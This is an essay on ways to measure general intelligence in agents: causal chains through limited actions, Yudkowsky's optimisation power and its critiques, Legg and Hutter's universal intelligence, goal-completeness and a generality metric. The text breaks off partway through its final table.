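# Measuring general capability by the range of goals an agent can reach with limited actions

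## Reaching distant goals with few kinds of action

General capability is the ability of a person, an animal or a machine to reach many different goals, including goals that nobody prepared it for. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and animal behaviour have tried to measure it. In one family of measures, the agent can do only a few things directly, and the researcher asks what it can still bring about at a distance, through tools, other people and long chains of cause and effect.

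A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can hunt far below the surface of the sea, but neither could survive attempting the other's feat. Humans travel faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal machines. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with this comparison to explain that human intelligence is general because people have no instinct for flight or deep diving but can solve problems their ancestors never faced.

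The diving half of the comparison holds up, though the essay's figure of miles for sperm whales looks too high. The foraging dives recorded in *Changes in dive behavior during naval sonar exposure* reached between 150 and 1,500 metres, the deepest just short of a mile. Schorr, Falcone and colleagues (2014) reported the record dive for a mammal, 2,992 metres by a Cuvier's beaked whale, in *First Long-Term Behavioral Records from Cuvier’s Beaked Whales*. In January 1960 Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh reached the bottom of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, 10,911 metres down, in the diving vessel Trieste.

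### Agents, goals and causal chains

Suppose someone in a room can affect the outside world only by telephone. They want a bridge built over a river fifty miles away, then a vaccine delivered to a village clinic, and then a song recorded.

This caller is an agent, which means something that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence (2023), in the section *2.1 Agents and Environments*, lists a dog, a worm, a trading program and a corporation as agents, and even a lamp under its looser definition (anything that acts in an environment). The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on. For the caller, it includes the telephone line, the people who answer, and through them the river, the clinic and the studio. A state is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as when there is no bridge, a contractor has idle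 crews, and a bank has not yet lent anything.

An action is what the agent does directly. The caller's actions are pressing keys and speaking. Hiring an engineer is an effect of those actions, and it can fail. Poole and Mackworth likewise distinguish a command from its result. In their example, a household agent may order twelve rolls of toilet paper and get none because the shop has run out.

A goal is a condition that a state either meets or does not, such as "traffic can cross the river". A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything the agent has observed so far. The textbook's toilet-paper agent has a short policy. If fewer than five dozen rolls remain and the price is under 90% of the 20-day average, it buys four dozen. Otherwise, it buys one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and none if not. The caller's policy has the same form, though nobody could write it out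 in full. For example, if the engineer declines, the caller rings another, and if the council wants a survey, the caller finds a surveyor.

The caller's words lead to the finished bridge through a causal chain, the sequence of intermediate events by which an action brings about a distant outcome. The caller persuades an engineer to draw up plans, the council approves the plans and issues a permit, the bank grants a loan on the strength of the permit, and the loan pays the steelworks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call an environment like the caller's "mediated" because the agent affects physical things only through human intermediaries. They rate agents on efficacy, meaning power to affect an environment, and put a given degree of control one level lower when the agent works through people than when it handles physical things itself.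 They offer this as a rule of thumb, and it is a rough one, since a persuasive caller may well get more steel moved than a crane operator.

### Why the limit matters

An agent with no limit on its actions could set every part of the world directly, so it could put all the bridge's girders in place in a single act. It would not need to look at the river, predict how a banker would react or decide what to do first, because the description of the finished bridge would be the whole plan. A machine that only copied descriptions into reality would do as well as a genius on this and every other goal, so an observer would learn nothing about such an agent's intelligence by watching it reach its goals.

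The argument assumes that the goal is given as a complete description of a state, but goals rarely are. "A bridge that carries lorries for fifty years" is a condition, and somebody still has to find an arrangement of steel that meets it. Finding an arrangement that meets "a vaccine that works" is harder still. Total control therefore lets an agent reach any state it can describe, but the agent may still have to work out which state to describe. This problem shrinks if the agent can freely try one arrangement after another until one meets the condition.

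At the opposite extreme, where an agent cannot affect its environment, intelligence does not help either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rightly give an agent that can only observe an efficacy of zero in every environment. If the phone line is cut, the caller cannot get a bridge built, however intelligent they are. Comparing agents by the goals they reach is informative only between these extremes, where the available actions can achieve the goal but working out how takes effort.

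### Few kinds of move, and few moves

An agent's actions can be limited in kind or in number. A telephone keypad, with its dozen keys, limits the kinds of action, and a prepaid card with ten minutes left on it limits the number. In *Counts of mechanical, external configurations compared to computational, internal configurations*, LaViers (2019) gives the example of a single light that is either on or off. It can send any message in Morse code if the sender has unlimited time, whereas a large array of lights can show a long message at once. Having only one light is therefore a serious handicap when time is short, but no handicap otherwise.

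The limits on kinds of move and number of moves can be measured together in bits, where one bit is one halving of the possibilities. In Twenty Questions, the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the list of things the other player might have in mind, so twenty answers can single out one item among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Zheng and Meister (2024) use this game to introduce the bit in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Choosing one of four keys takes two halvings, so ten presses amount to 20 bits and allow 4¹⁰ sequences, which is also 1,048,576. In general, n moves, each chosen from k kinds, allow kⁿ sequences, or n × log₂ k bits. Doubling the presses from ten to twenty therefore doubles the bits to 40 (about a trillion sequences), while doubling the keys from four to eight adds only one bit per press, giving 30 bits for ten presses.

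The number of possible sequences can be much larger than the number of results. If the four keys belong to a lock that responds only to the last press, a million sequences lead to four outcomes. LaViers's figures illustrate a similar point. She counts the configurations that a machine can display, and gets about 353 bits for NAO, a small humanoid robot, including its lights. For the water cannons and lights of the Bellagio fountains in Las Vegas, she gets 27,372 bits. The fountains score far higher but cannot fetch a glass of water, so the number would be a poor measure of capability. LaViers offers it only as a measure of expressiveness.

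Counting sequences also leaves out the agent's ability to respond to feedback. Suppose the agent hears one of two tones after each of its ten presses and can use the tones it has heard so far to choose the next press. A policy must then specify a choice for 1 situation at the first press, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on up to 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023 situations. With four options per press, there are 4¹⁰²³ possible policies, so picking one takes 2,046 bits, compared with 20 for a fixed sequence.

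By this measure, a telephone is a milder limit than it looks, because it takes away hands and legs but leaves most of language. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of many kinds of human behaviour, from typing to memory contests, at around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such a rate measures how much a person's actions reduce uncertainty about the outcome of a task each second. The rate depends on which keys a person presses, not how hard. Researchers contest the figure of 10, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which also gives a rate for speech of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) uses a language model's predictions of the words to estimate a lower rate for conversational English, about 13 bits per second. More predictable words carry less information, so the estimate depends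 on how good the predictor is.

Even at 13 bits per second, a ten-minute call carries nearly 8,000 bits. Picking one project out of a million takes 20 bits, or less than two seconds of speech. The caller can therefore choose among a vast number of different messages, but may not know whom to call or which words will persuade them.

### Breadth, steps, time and size

People who call an achievement impressive may mean any of four quantities. Breadth is how many different goals an agent can reach when assigned them one at a time, such as a bridge, then a vaccine, then a song. The number of steps is how many intermediate results the agent must produce to reach one goal. Elapsed time is how long it takes to reach the goal, including the months the agent spends waiting for concrete to harden. The size of the final effect is how much of the world changes.

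A few invented cases at the telephone show how easily these come apart.

| What the caller does | Goals reached | Steps | Elapsed time | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one call to a firm that handles everything, and the firm builds the bridge | 1 | 1 | 3 years | Large |
| Reports a cracked girder, and the authorities close the bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 hour | Large |
| Finds players, a studio and an engineer for the song | 1 | 30 | 2 days | Small |
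| Arranges bridge, vaccine and song, each through separate calls | 3 | 200 | 3 years | Large |

The three-year project in the top row took less doing than the weekend recording. Only the bottom row says anything about breadth.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep several of these apart by scoring agents separately on generality, goal complexity, efficacy and autonomy, which is freedom from supervision. In their profiles, a Waymo self-driving car scores higher than the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy and goal complexity, but lower on generality. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets the lowest of these generality scores because it plays only that game. The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they show that agents can rank differently on different quantities. Still, the quantities are hard to keep separate. To gauge complexity, the researchers first propose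 the number of steps in a plan, then turn to how long a task is compared with what people typically need, although a long task need not have many steps.

Steps are also hard to count because one action can set off many events. Someone who tips over the first of a thousand dominoes starts a chain of a thousand events but makes only one choice. If the count is meant to measure the agent's capability, it should cover the points where the agent could have chosen wrongly.

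### The agent or its circumstances, general ability or a routine

Anyone who measures capability by goals reached has to check whether a high score reflects the agent or its circumstances, and whether a long chain of actions shows general ability or only one well-prepared routine.

If the caller moves from a city full of engineers and lenders to a country with neither, the same policy no longer gets a bridge built, though the caller is just as intelligent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make efficacy depend on the agent and the environment together, and note that one underlying AI model can have very different profiles depending on the tools its developers attach to it. The measure can also credit an agent with other people's knowledge. The caller doesn't need to know why bridges stand up, because the engineer does. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* attributes human flying and diving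 to the versatility of human minds, but Piccard and Walsh also needed the Trieste, which belonged to the United States Navy and drew on centuries of other people's metalwork. Two equally clever people with no tools could not have dived as deep as the whale.

An examiner can partly address this by giving every candidate the same telephone, the same directory and ten minutes. Differences in results then come from the candidates or from luck. They may still depend on the choice of telephone, since a candidate who happens to speak the local language has an advantage.

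The same essay describes two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, so she would do better on a test confined to them. Her weakness would show only when she had to drive somewhere new. A caller using Alice's method would follow a script that listed two hundred numbers to ring in order and the words to say to each. The bridge would be built at the end of a very long chain, but the caller would only have read aloud. As Poole and Mackworth point out, such an agent need remember only its place in the list. A long chain can even count against an agent, because a caller who needs two hundred calls may have missed a firm that would have arranged everything after one.

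Switching the goal from a bridge to a vaccine to a song exposes a caller with a single script, but not one with a script for each goal, so the test has to include goals that whoever prepared the caller did not foresee. The essay recommends asking how much an agent learns, not how much it knows. It acknowledges that it offers no way of quantifying challenges and environments that would turn this into a formal definition, but mentions one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which treats intelligence as success at goals across many environments.

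The length of the chain is still some evidence of capability, but how much depends on how often a call gets an answer that the script does not cover. Suppose each of the two hundred calls independently has a 1% chance of getting such an answer. A caller who only follows the script then finishes about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), so a caller who finishes nine in ten such projects must be responding to the unexpected answers. If every call always goes as planned, the caller who only follows the script always finishes too, and we cannot use the length of the chain to distinguish the two callers.

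## Optimisation power: how small a target was hit

An observer who cannot tell from two hundred calls whether the caller is clever or only reading a script could instead look at the finished bridge and ask how likely a result that good would have been if nobody had made the calls. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this question into a number. It defines optimisation power as how improbable, in bits, an outcome at least as good would have been without the agent.

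### Counting the bits

The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, from the agent's point of view, and a default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or acted at random. The observer adds up the default probabilities of the outcome that happened and of every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher, then takes the negative base-two logarithm of the total. For an outcome x and default probabilities p:

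OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summing over every outcome y at least as good as x.

Suppose an agent gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. Halving the set twice leaves a quarter, so the agent scores 2 bits. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel give this example in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). The best of the eight would score 3 bits and the worst 0.

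Outcomes are seldom equally likely. Suppose that, without the caller, the town by the river has these prospects for the next ten years:

| Outcome, best first | Default probability | Probability of doing at least this well | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road bridge | 1/64 | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| Footbridge | 3/64 | 4/64 | 4 bits |
| Ferry | 12/64 | 16/64 | 2 bits |
| No crossing | 48/64 | 64/64 | 0 bits |

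If the observer had given the four outcomes equal weight, the footbridge would have scored 1 bit instead of 4. When an action's result is uncertain, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average the scores, so a call with an even chance of producing a footbridge or nothing scores 2 bits.

Pure chance also produces a positive score, averaging about 1.1 bits when there are eight equally likely outcomes. Alex Altair (2023) makes a similar point in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* and prefers to subtract the score of the state a system started in from the score of the state it reached. Either way, a single result of 1 or 2 bits is very little evidence of an agent, whereas chance produces a result of 20 bits or more about once in a million tries.

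Bits from unrelated projects add up because their probabilities multiply. A one-in-four success (2 bits) and a one-in-eight success (3 bits) together have a probability of one in 32, or 5 bits. But the total doesn't show breadth, since twenty unrelated coin-toss successes add up to 20 bits, about the same as a single one-in-a-million success.

The observer also has to know what the agent wants. After thirty coin flips, somebody could claim that the coin had been aiming for exactly that string of heads and tails, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal must make the whole description of what happens shorter, goal included. Stating the string as the coin's goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so the goal explains nothing. "The caller wants a way across the river" is short and predicts much of what the caller does next.

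### Why bits are not intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires succeeding in many kinds of situation and using few resources to do so.

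Yudkowsky explained both additions in a sequel the following day. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had a great deal of optimisation power over chessboards and none over anything else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength. Biological evolution does work across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it tests designs by building organisms that live or die, millions of times over, and Yudkowsky thought this so wasteful that he put evolution's intelligence at zero.

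To capture efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense and recommended using the production function from economics, which describes how output changes as each input changes. In his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are identical, but he suspected that the second mind is much better designed. The arithmetic supports this, because random guessing would need about a trillion tries to find a 40-bit result and about a trillion trillion to find an 80-bit one, so reaching 80 bits is much harder than reaching 40 bits twice.

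He was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That seems right, though it leaves two agents unranked when one does better but uses more resources.

To put a number on general capability, someone would still have to choose the domains and weight them, convert computing time, money and steel into a common unit, work out what each agent wants, and supply a default distribution for every domain. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. He offered it as a gold standard, much as statisticians treat Bayes's rule as the ideal even when they can only approximate it. This defence suits optimisation power, which has a definite value once the ranking and the default are fixed. It is much weaker for efficient cross-domain optimisation, because the domains and the unit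 of resources still have to be chosen.

### What would have happened without the agent

The same outcome scores differently under different defaults, and the definition doesn't specify which default to use. Altair gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. An observer might start from total ignorance and treat every position in the space around the two planets as equally likely, or might consider only outcomes that the rocket's fuel allows, or only orbits of the right energy that pass through the launch site. The more the observer takes as known, the less surprising the landing and the lower the score. Altair accepts this and treats the default as a choice about what to measure against.

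Some choices of default lead to silly results. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an agent that wants to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the default is a string of random digits, the agent scores 33 bits on a ten-digit printer and 66 bits on a twenty-digit one, even though the task is equally trivial on both.

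A critic in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought the dependence on probabilities was a deeper flaw. The critic argued that someone who fully understood a machine would always know what it was about to do, so its results would never be surprising and it would no longer count as optimising. A defender answered with the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Learning exactly how the robot works does not change that score, because the default is what happens in the room without the robot. The defender added that an experimenter can observe this default rather than imagine it, by setting up the same mess twice, putting the robot in only once, and recording what happens each time.

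This answers the critic, and it means the default can be measured wherever the experiment can be repeated. But confirming a probability of 1 in 2,048 takes thousands of rooms without robots, and confirming a score of 40 bits would take more than a trillion such rooms. The default for the town by the river still has to be estimated, because the town has only one history.

Another comment on the same post describes two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by the presser's own standards, and the other produces a taco. If the default is that nobody presses anything, the perfect world is vastly less likely than a taco, so pressing its button scores far more bits. The commenter considers fixing this by choosing default probabilities that reflect how hard each outcome is to get in the circumstances (a taco is easy to find in Berkeley and hard to find in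 a desert), but objects that working out those probabilities is nearly the whole problem the measure was supposed to solve.

A default of random action handles the buttons better. Someone who pressed one of them at random would get the perfect world half the time, so choosing it deliberately scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0. One bit is a reasonable score for knowing which of two buttons to press. The rest of the credit belongs to whoever built them. (Empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into outcomes, also comes to 1 bit here.)

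Random action is a poor default for the telephone, however. Random presses of the ten digit keys produce a particular eleven-digit number once in 10¹¹ attempts, so a caller would score 36.5 bits just for ringing their mother. No default seems to suit both cases, and I would trust a comparison of two agents' scores only if both used the same default.

### Kings, exhaustive search and easy problems

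Hanson's objection about wealth has a similar answer. Armstrong pointed out that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He did not count this against the measure, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is, and the king can get more done. An observer who cares about the king's mind can instead use a default in which somebody acts at random from the same position, so that the king gets no credit for what anyone in that position would bring about. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* saw no conflict, because wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. That is often true, but the intelligence belongs to the people hired.

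The measure also leaves out the number of attempts, and changing the default does not fix this. When Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) whether anyone had a fully defined version, one commenter replied that the existing one gives the top score to exhaustive search, a program that tries every possibility. Armstrong argued that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has, and that a program that runs out of time before it finds anything scores zero. The commenter largely accepted this, but pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then score differently, so anyone using the measure has to state the time limit. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm on its own has no score. Even with a stated limit, exhaustive search ties with a more intelligent method whenever both finish in time.

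Armstrong's own criticism was that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. Commenters on his post replied that this is a virtue of the measure. If half of all possible solutions already achieve 99% of the maximum value, another hundred bits can add almost no value, and the fault lies with the problem, not the agent. I think the commenters are right about that, but Armstrong's point stands because bits alone are not enough to predict how much difference an agent will make.

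Bits don't track difficulty very well either, as another commenter there showed. Suppose exactly one string of a thousand binary digits is correct, so that finding it scores 1,000 bits whatever the task. In one version of the task, the string is the number that completes a sum, and subtraction gives the answer. In the other, it is the only combination of a thousand yes-or-no settings that satisfies a set of logical conditions, and no known method is quick for every problem of this kind.

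A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives a stronger example of the mismatch. The task is to write ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a program of a few lines can do it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song when read as an audio file, so composing one scores fewer bits. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy because people see the short program at once, and that a mind that could only submit random strings and learn whether each had passed would find the song easier. He's right, but this limits the measure's usefulness, because the bits rank problems by their difficulty for a random guesser, and the agents whose capability people want to measure do not guess at random.

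### Adding strength of preference

A ranking shows that the caller prefers a road bridge to a footbridge, but not by how much. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a second-best outcome to score more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. A utility function is the usual way to express such differences. It gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, or expected utility. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so a score that changes under either operation isn't a measure of the agent alone.

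They started with the fraction of expected utility under the default distribution that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converted it into bits. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the top two supply all of the total of 19, so the middle outcome scores 0 bits. Adding 10 to each utility leaves the preferences unchanged, but the top two then supply 39 out of 49, so the middle outcome scores about 0.33 bits.

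Measuring every utility from the worst outcome removes this problem, but makes the score depend on what the worst outcome is, even if it can't happen. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the middle outcome's score from 0 bits to 0.58. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula because of this sensitivity, though they seem to have the direction wrong. They write that a bad enough catastrophe can make the score arbitrarily low. By their definition, as the catastrophe gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original figure (0.585 bits here), which doesn't depend on strength of preference. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to the total, so the middle one scores 0 bits whether its utility is 9 or 1.

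They also examined John Wentworth's proposal to convert utilities into probabilities by making an outcome's probability grow exponentially with its utility. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities. Multiplying all the utilities by 5 therefore makes the agent appear to have gained five times as many bits.

Three months later, the same two researchers wrote down what they wanted from a measure and found that the demands nearly exclude one another. Six of the demands were precise:

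- small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the score
- multiplying all the utilities by a positive number makes no difference
- adding a constant to them makes no difference
- an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero
- higher expected utility always scores higher
- a random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores

They proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the expected value of the utility function, with the zero set at the default and some rule for choosing the unit. Such a measure is consistent but adds nothing to expected utility, although their seventh, informal requirement was that it be interesting. The proof does not rule out an ingenious choice of unit, so they called it moderately strong evidence rather than a full impossibility result.

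Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the six, and one of their counterexamples shows why this matters for agents that take risks. Three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. Another gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits, so the measure favours a gamble that the agent would turn down.

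Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops only the requirement about mixtures. His score is the smallest shift away from the default probabilities that would achieve an expected utility at least as high, so an agent gets no credit for disturbing the world more than it needs to. Altair sees less need for a repair because, in his view, optimisation is just movement up a ranking, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a crater, and only agents that choose between gambles need utilities. This keeps the original measure usable for systems like the ball, but people who want to compare agents are mostly interested in ones that have to choose between gambles.

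### What the end state leaves out

All of these scores depend only on outcomes and their probabilities, not on the steps in between. A caller gets the same 6 bits for the same road bridge whether they ring one firm or make two hundred separate calls. A caller who has the permit, the loan and the steel, but no crossing yet, gets 0. Altair makes the same point about the rocket. If the ranking concerns only whether the samples are safely on Earth, samples waiting on the launch pad rank no higher than samples that blew up after take-off.

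A long chain of steps raises the score only if it makes the outcome less likely under the default distribution. If a project needs twenty independent steps, each with an even chance of happening without the agent, finishing it scores 20 bits. Finishing a project with a single step also scores 20 bits if that step had one chance in 1,048,576 of happening without the agent.

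## Universal intelligence: success averaged over many environments

Yudkowsky wanted intelligence to mean success in many domains, but he left open which domains to include and how to weight them. A year before his essay, Legg and Hutter (2007) had proposed answers to both questions in *Universal Intelligence*. Their measure includes every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, and it gives less weight to environments that need longer programs.

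Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists. The definitions share the idea that a person deals with their surroundings, tries to succeed at something there, and has to learn because some of what they meet is new. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

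### Rewards instead of instructions

An examiner comparing a dog, a chess program and a person can't explain a goal to all three in words, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. Each time the agent acts, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and finding out what earns reward is part of the test. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but an agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

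The timing of rewards matters for long causal chains. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads 936 to 900. Researchers often handle this by reducing a reward's value by a fixed percentage for each round of delay. At 5%, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter instead let the timing of rewards differ between environments, and require only that the total reward in each never exceeds 1. An environment may therefore give no reward until the thousandth action.

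### The formula

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, represented by its policy.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
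- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the final score.

A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

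Here is a toy version with three environments and two agents. The numbers are invented, and a real description of chess would be far longer than 6 bits.

| Environment | Description | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left of two buttons pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons each time pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Winning at chess pays | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |
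| Weighted total | | | 0.016 | 0.325 |

The learner scores about twenty times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation.

Their examples also include a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward each round, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward always rests, while one that considers the next two rewards will climb. Planning further ahead can raise the score, but a longer chain of steps doesn't make an environment count for more. A slide with a thousand identical rungs takes only about ten more bits to describe than a slide with one. If each of the thousand steps required a different, arbitrary choice between two buttons, the description would need about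 a thousand bits, giving the environment practically no weight. Most of the score an agent can earn from long chains therefore comes from repetitive ones.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, cannot be computed, and neither can the sum that depends on it. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will ever finish running.

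Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, not a test. They suggest that a test could generate random environments, try the agent in each and weight the results by program length. A related measure of complexity, Levin's Kt, also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the C-test, a set of letter puzzles whose difficulty is calculated rather than judged by how many people fail. The puzzle "a, d, g, j, _" has complexity 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, _" has complexity 14. (The answers are m and d.) But the puzzles are passive, since nothing the candidate writes affects what comes next.

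The other difficulty, which would remain even if somebody could compute the sum, is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose we switch to a reference machine that encodes chess in 1 bit and the two button environments in 4 and 5 bits. The chess program's score rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to 0.08, though neither agent has changed.

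A theorem guarantees that changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. For ordinary machines this program is fairly short, but each bit can change an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a program of only 100 bits allows the weights to shift by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they had no proof of this and no principled way to pick one machine. The reference machine thus plays much the same role as the default distribution in Yudkowsky's measure.

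Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter give no credit for using few resources. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would give full marks to a gigantic table that listed the right response to every situation, so a caller with a script for every possible answer would score as well as one who improvises. François Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

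### Which goals should count

In 2023 Liron Shapira proposed another way to describe breadth, called goal-completeness. A goal-complete AI accepts any goal and chooses actions that steer the future towards it. He based the idea on the history of electronics. The arcade game Breakout had circuits that could run only Breakout, whereas even an electric toothbrush now contains a general-purpose processor running software. Shapira expects AI to make the same shift, from systems for particular tasks to one engine that can pursue any goal.

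Critics replied with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, if every possible assignment of values to options is equally likely, no method of searching for the best option beats blind search on average. For example, if each of three doors either hides a prize or doesn't, there are eight equally likely arrangements. If someone opens the first door and finds a prize, four arrangements remain. The second door hides a prize in two of them, so the searcher has learned nothing about the second door from opening the first. The critics concluded that a superintelligence would do no better than random action when averaged over all possible goals, most of which would be absurd, such as putting every atom in the universe in an exact position.

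That conclusion doesn't follow for a goal-complete AI, because it receives its goal as an input and so knows what it has to achieve, while the searcher at the doors doesn't know where the prizes are. For example, if a lock has four possible outcomes and a goal is any set of outcomes that counts as success, there are 16 possible goals, including an impossible one that no outcome satisfies. Averaged over all 16, random key presses succeed half the time, while an agent that knows what each key does succeeds at 15.

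If every possible future were equally likely whatever had happened so far, as the theorem assumes, past key presses would give no evidence about the next one, and no agent could learn what its keys do. The usual reply is that the world is more regular than this, and keys that worked yesterday mostly work today. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their formula doesn't use.

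Shapira's side made a similar point about goals. Most conceivable computer programs would print strings of 10¹⁰⁰ random digits, which no computer on Earth could finish, but nobody concludes from this that computers aren't general-purpose machines. The goals that matter are the ones people actually set each other, and people can usually think of something useful to do about those. One critic then asked whether a machine that tries random actions until it reaches the goal would count as goal-complete. Shapira's side answered that such a machine is a degenerate case, because it steers too slowly to be effective. Goal-completeness therefore needs a measure of how strongly an agent steers, and they pointed to Yudkowsky's.

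The reply to the theorem is convincing, but it makes an agent's measured breadth depend on which goals someone chooses to count. A chess program fails at everything on a list that includes building bridges, developing vaccines and writing songs, but succeeds at nearly everything on a list of a thousand chess endings. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't need a handmade list, but choosing its reference machine involves a similar choice.

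### Equal averages, different generality

An average can hide large differences between agents, even when everyone agrees on the list of goals. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures capability, which is how much an agent can do, separately from generality, which is how consistently it succeeds at everything up to a given difficulty.

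Their method needs a difficulty h for each task. Plotting the agent's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty gives a curve, and capability Ψ is the area under it. To find the generality, they weight each success by its difficulty and add up the results:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

The spread is zero for an agent that succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at every harder one. It grows as the agent fails at more easy tasks and succeeds at more hard ones.

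Suppose three callers take on projects with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. The improviser completes every project up to level 5 and none above it. The script reader has memorised scripts for half the projects at every level. The third caller, a bored expert, fails every project up to level 5 but completes all the harder ones.

| Caller | Average success | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
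|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improviser | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
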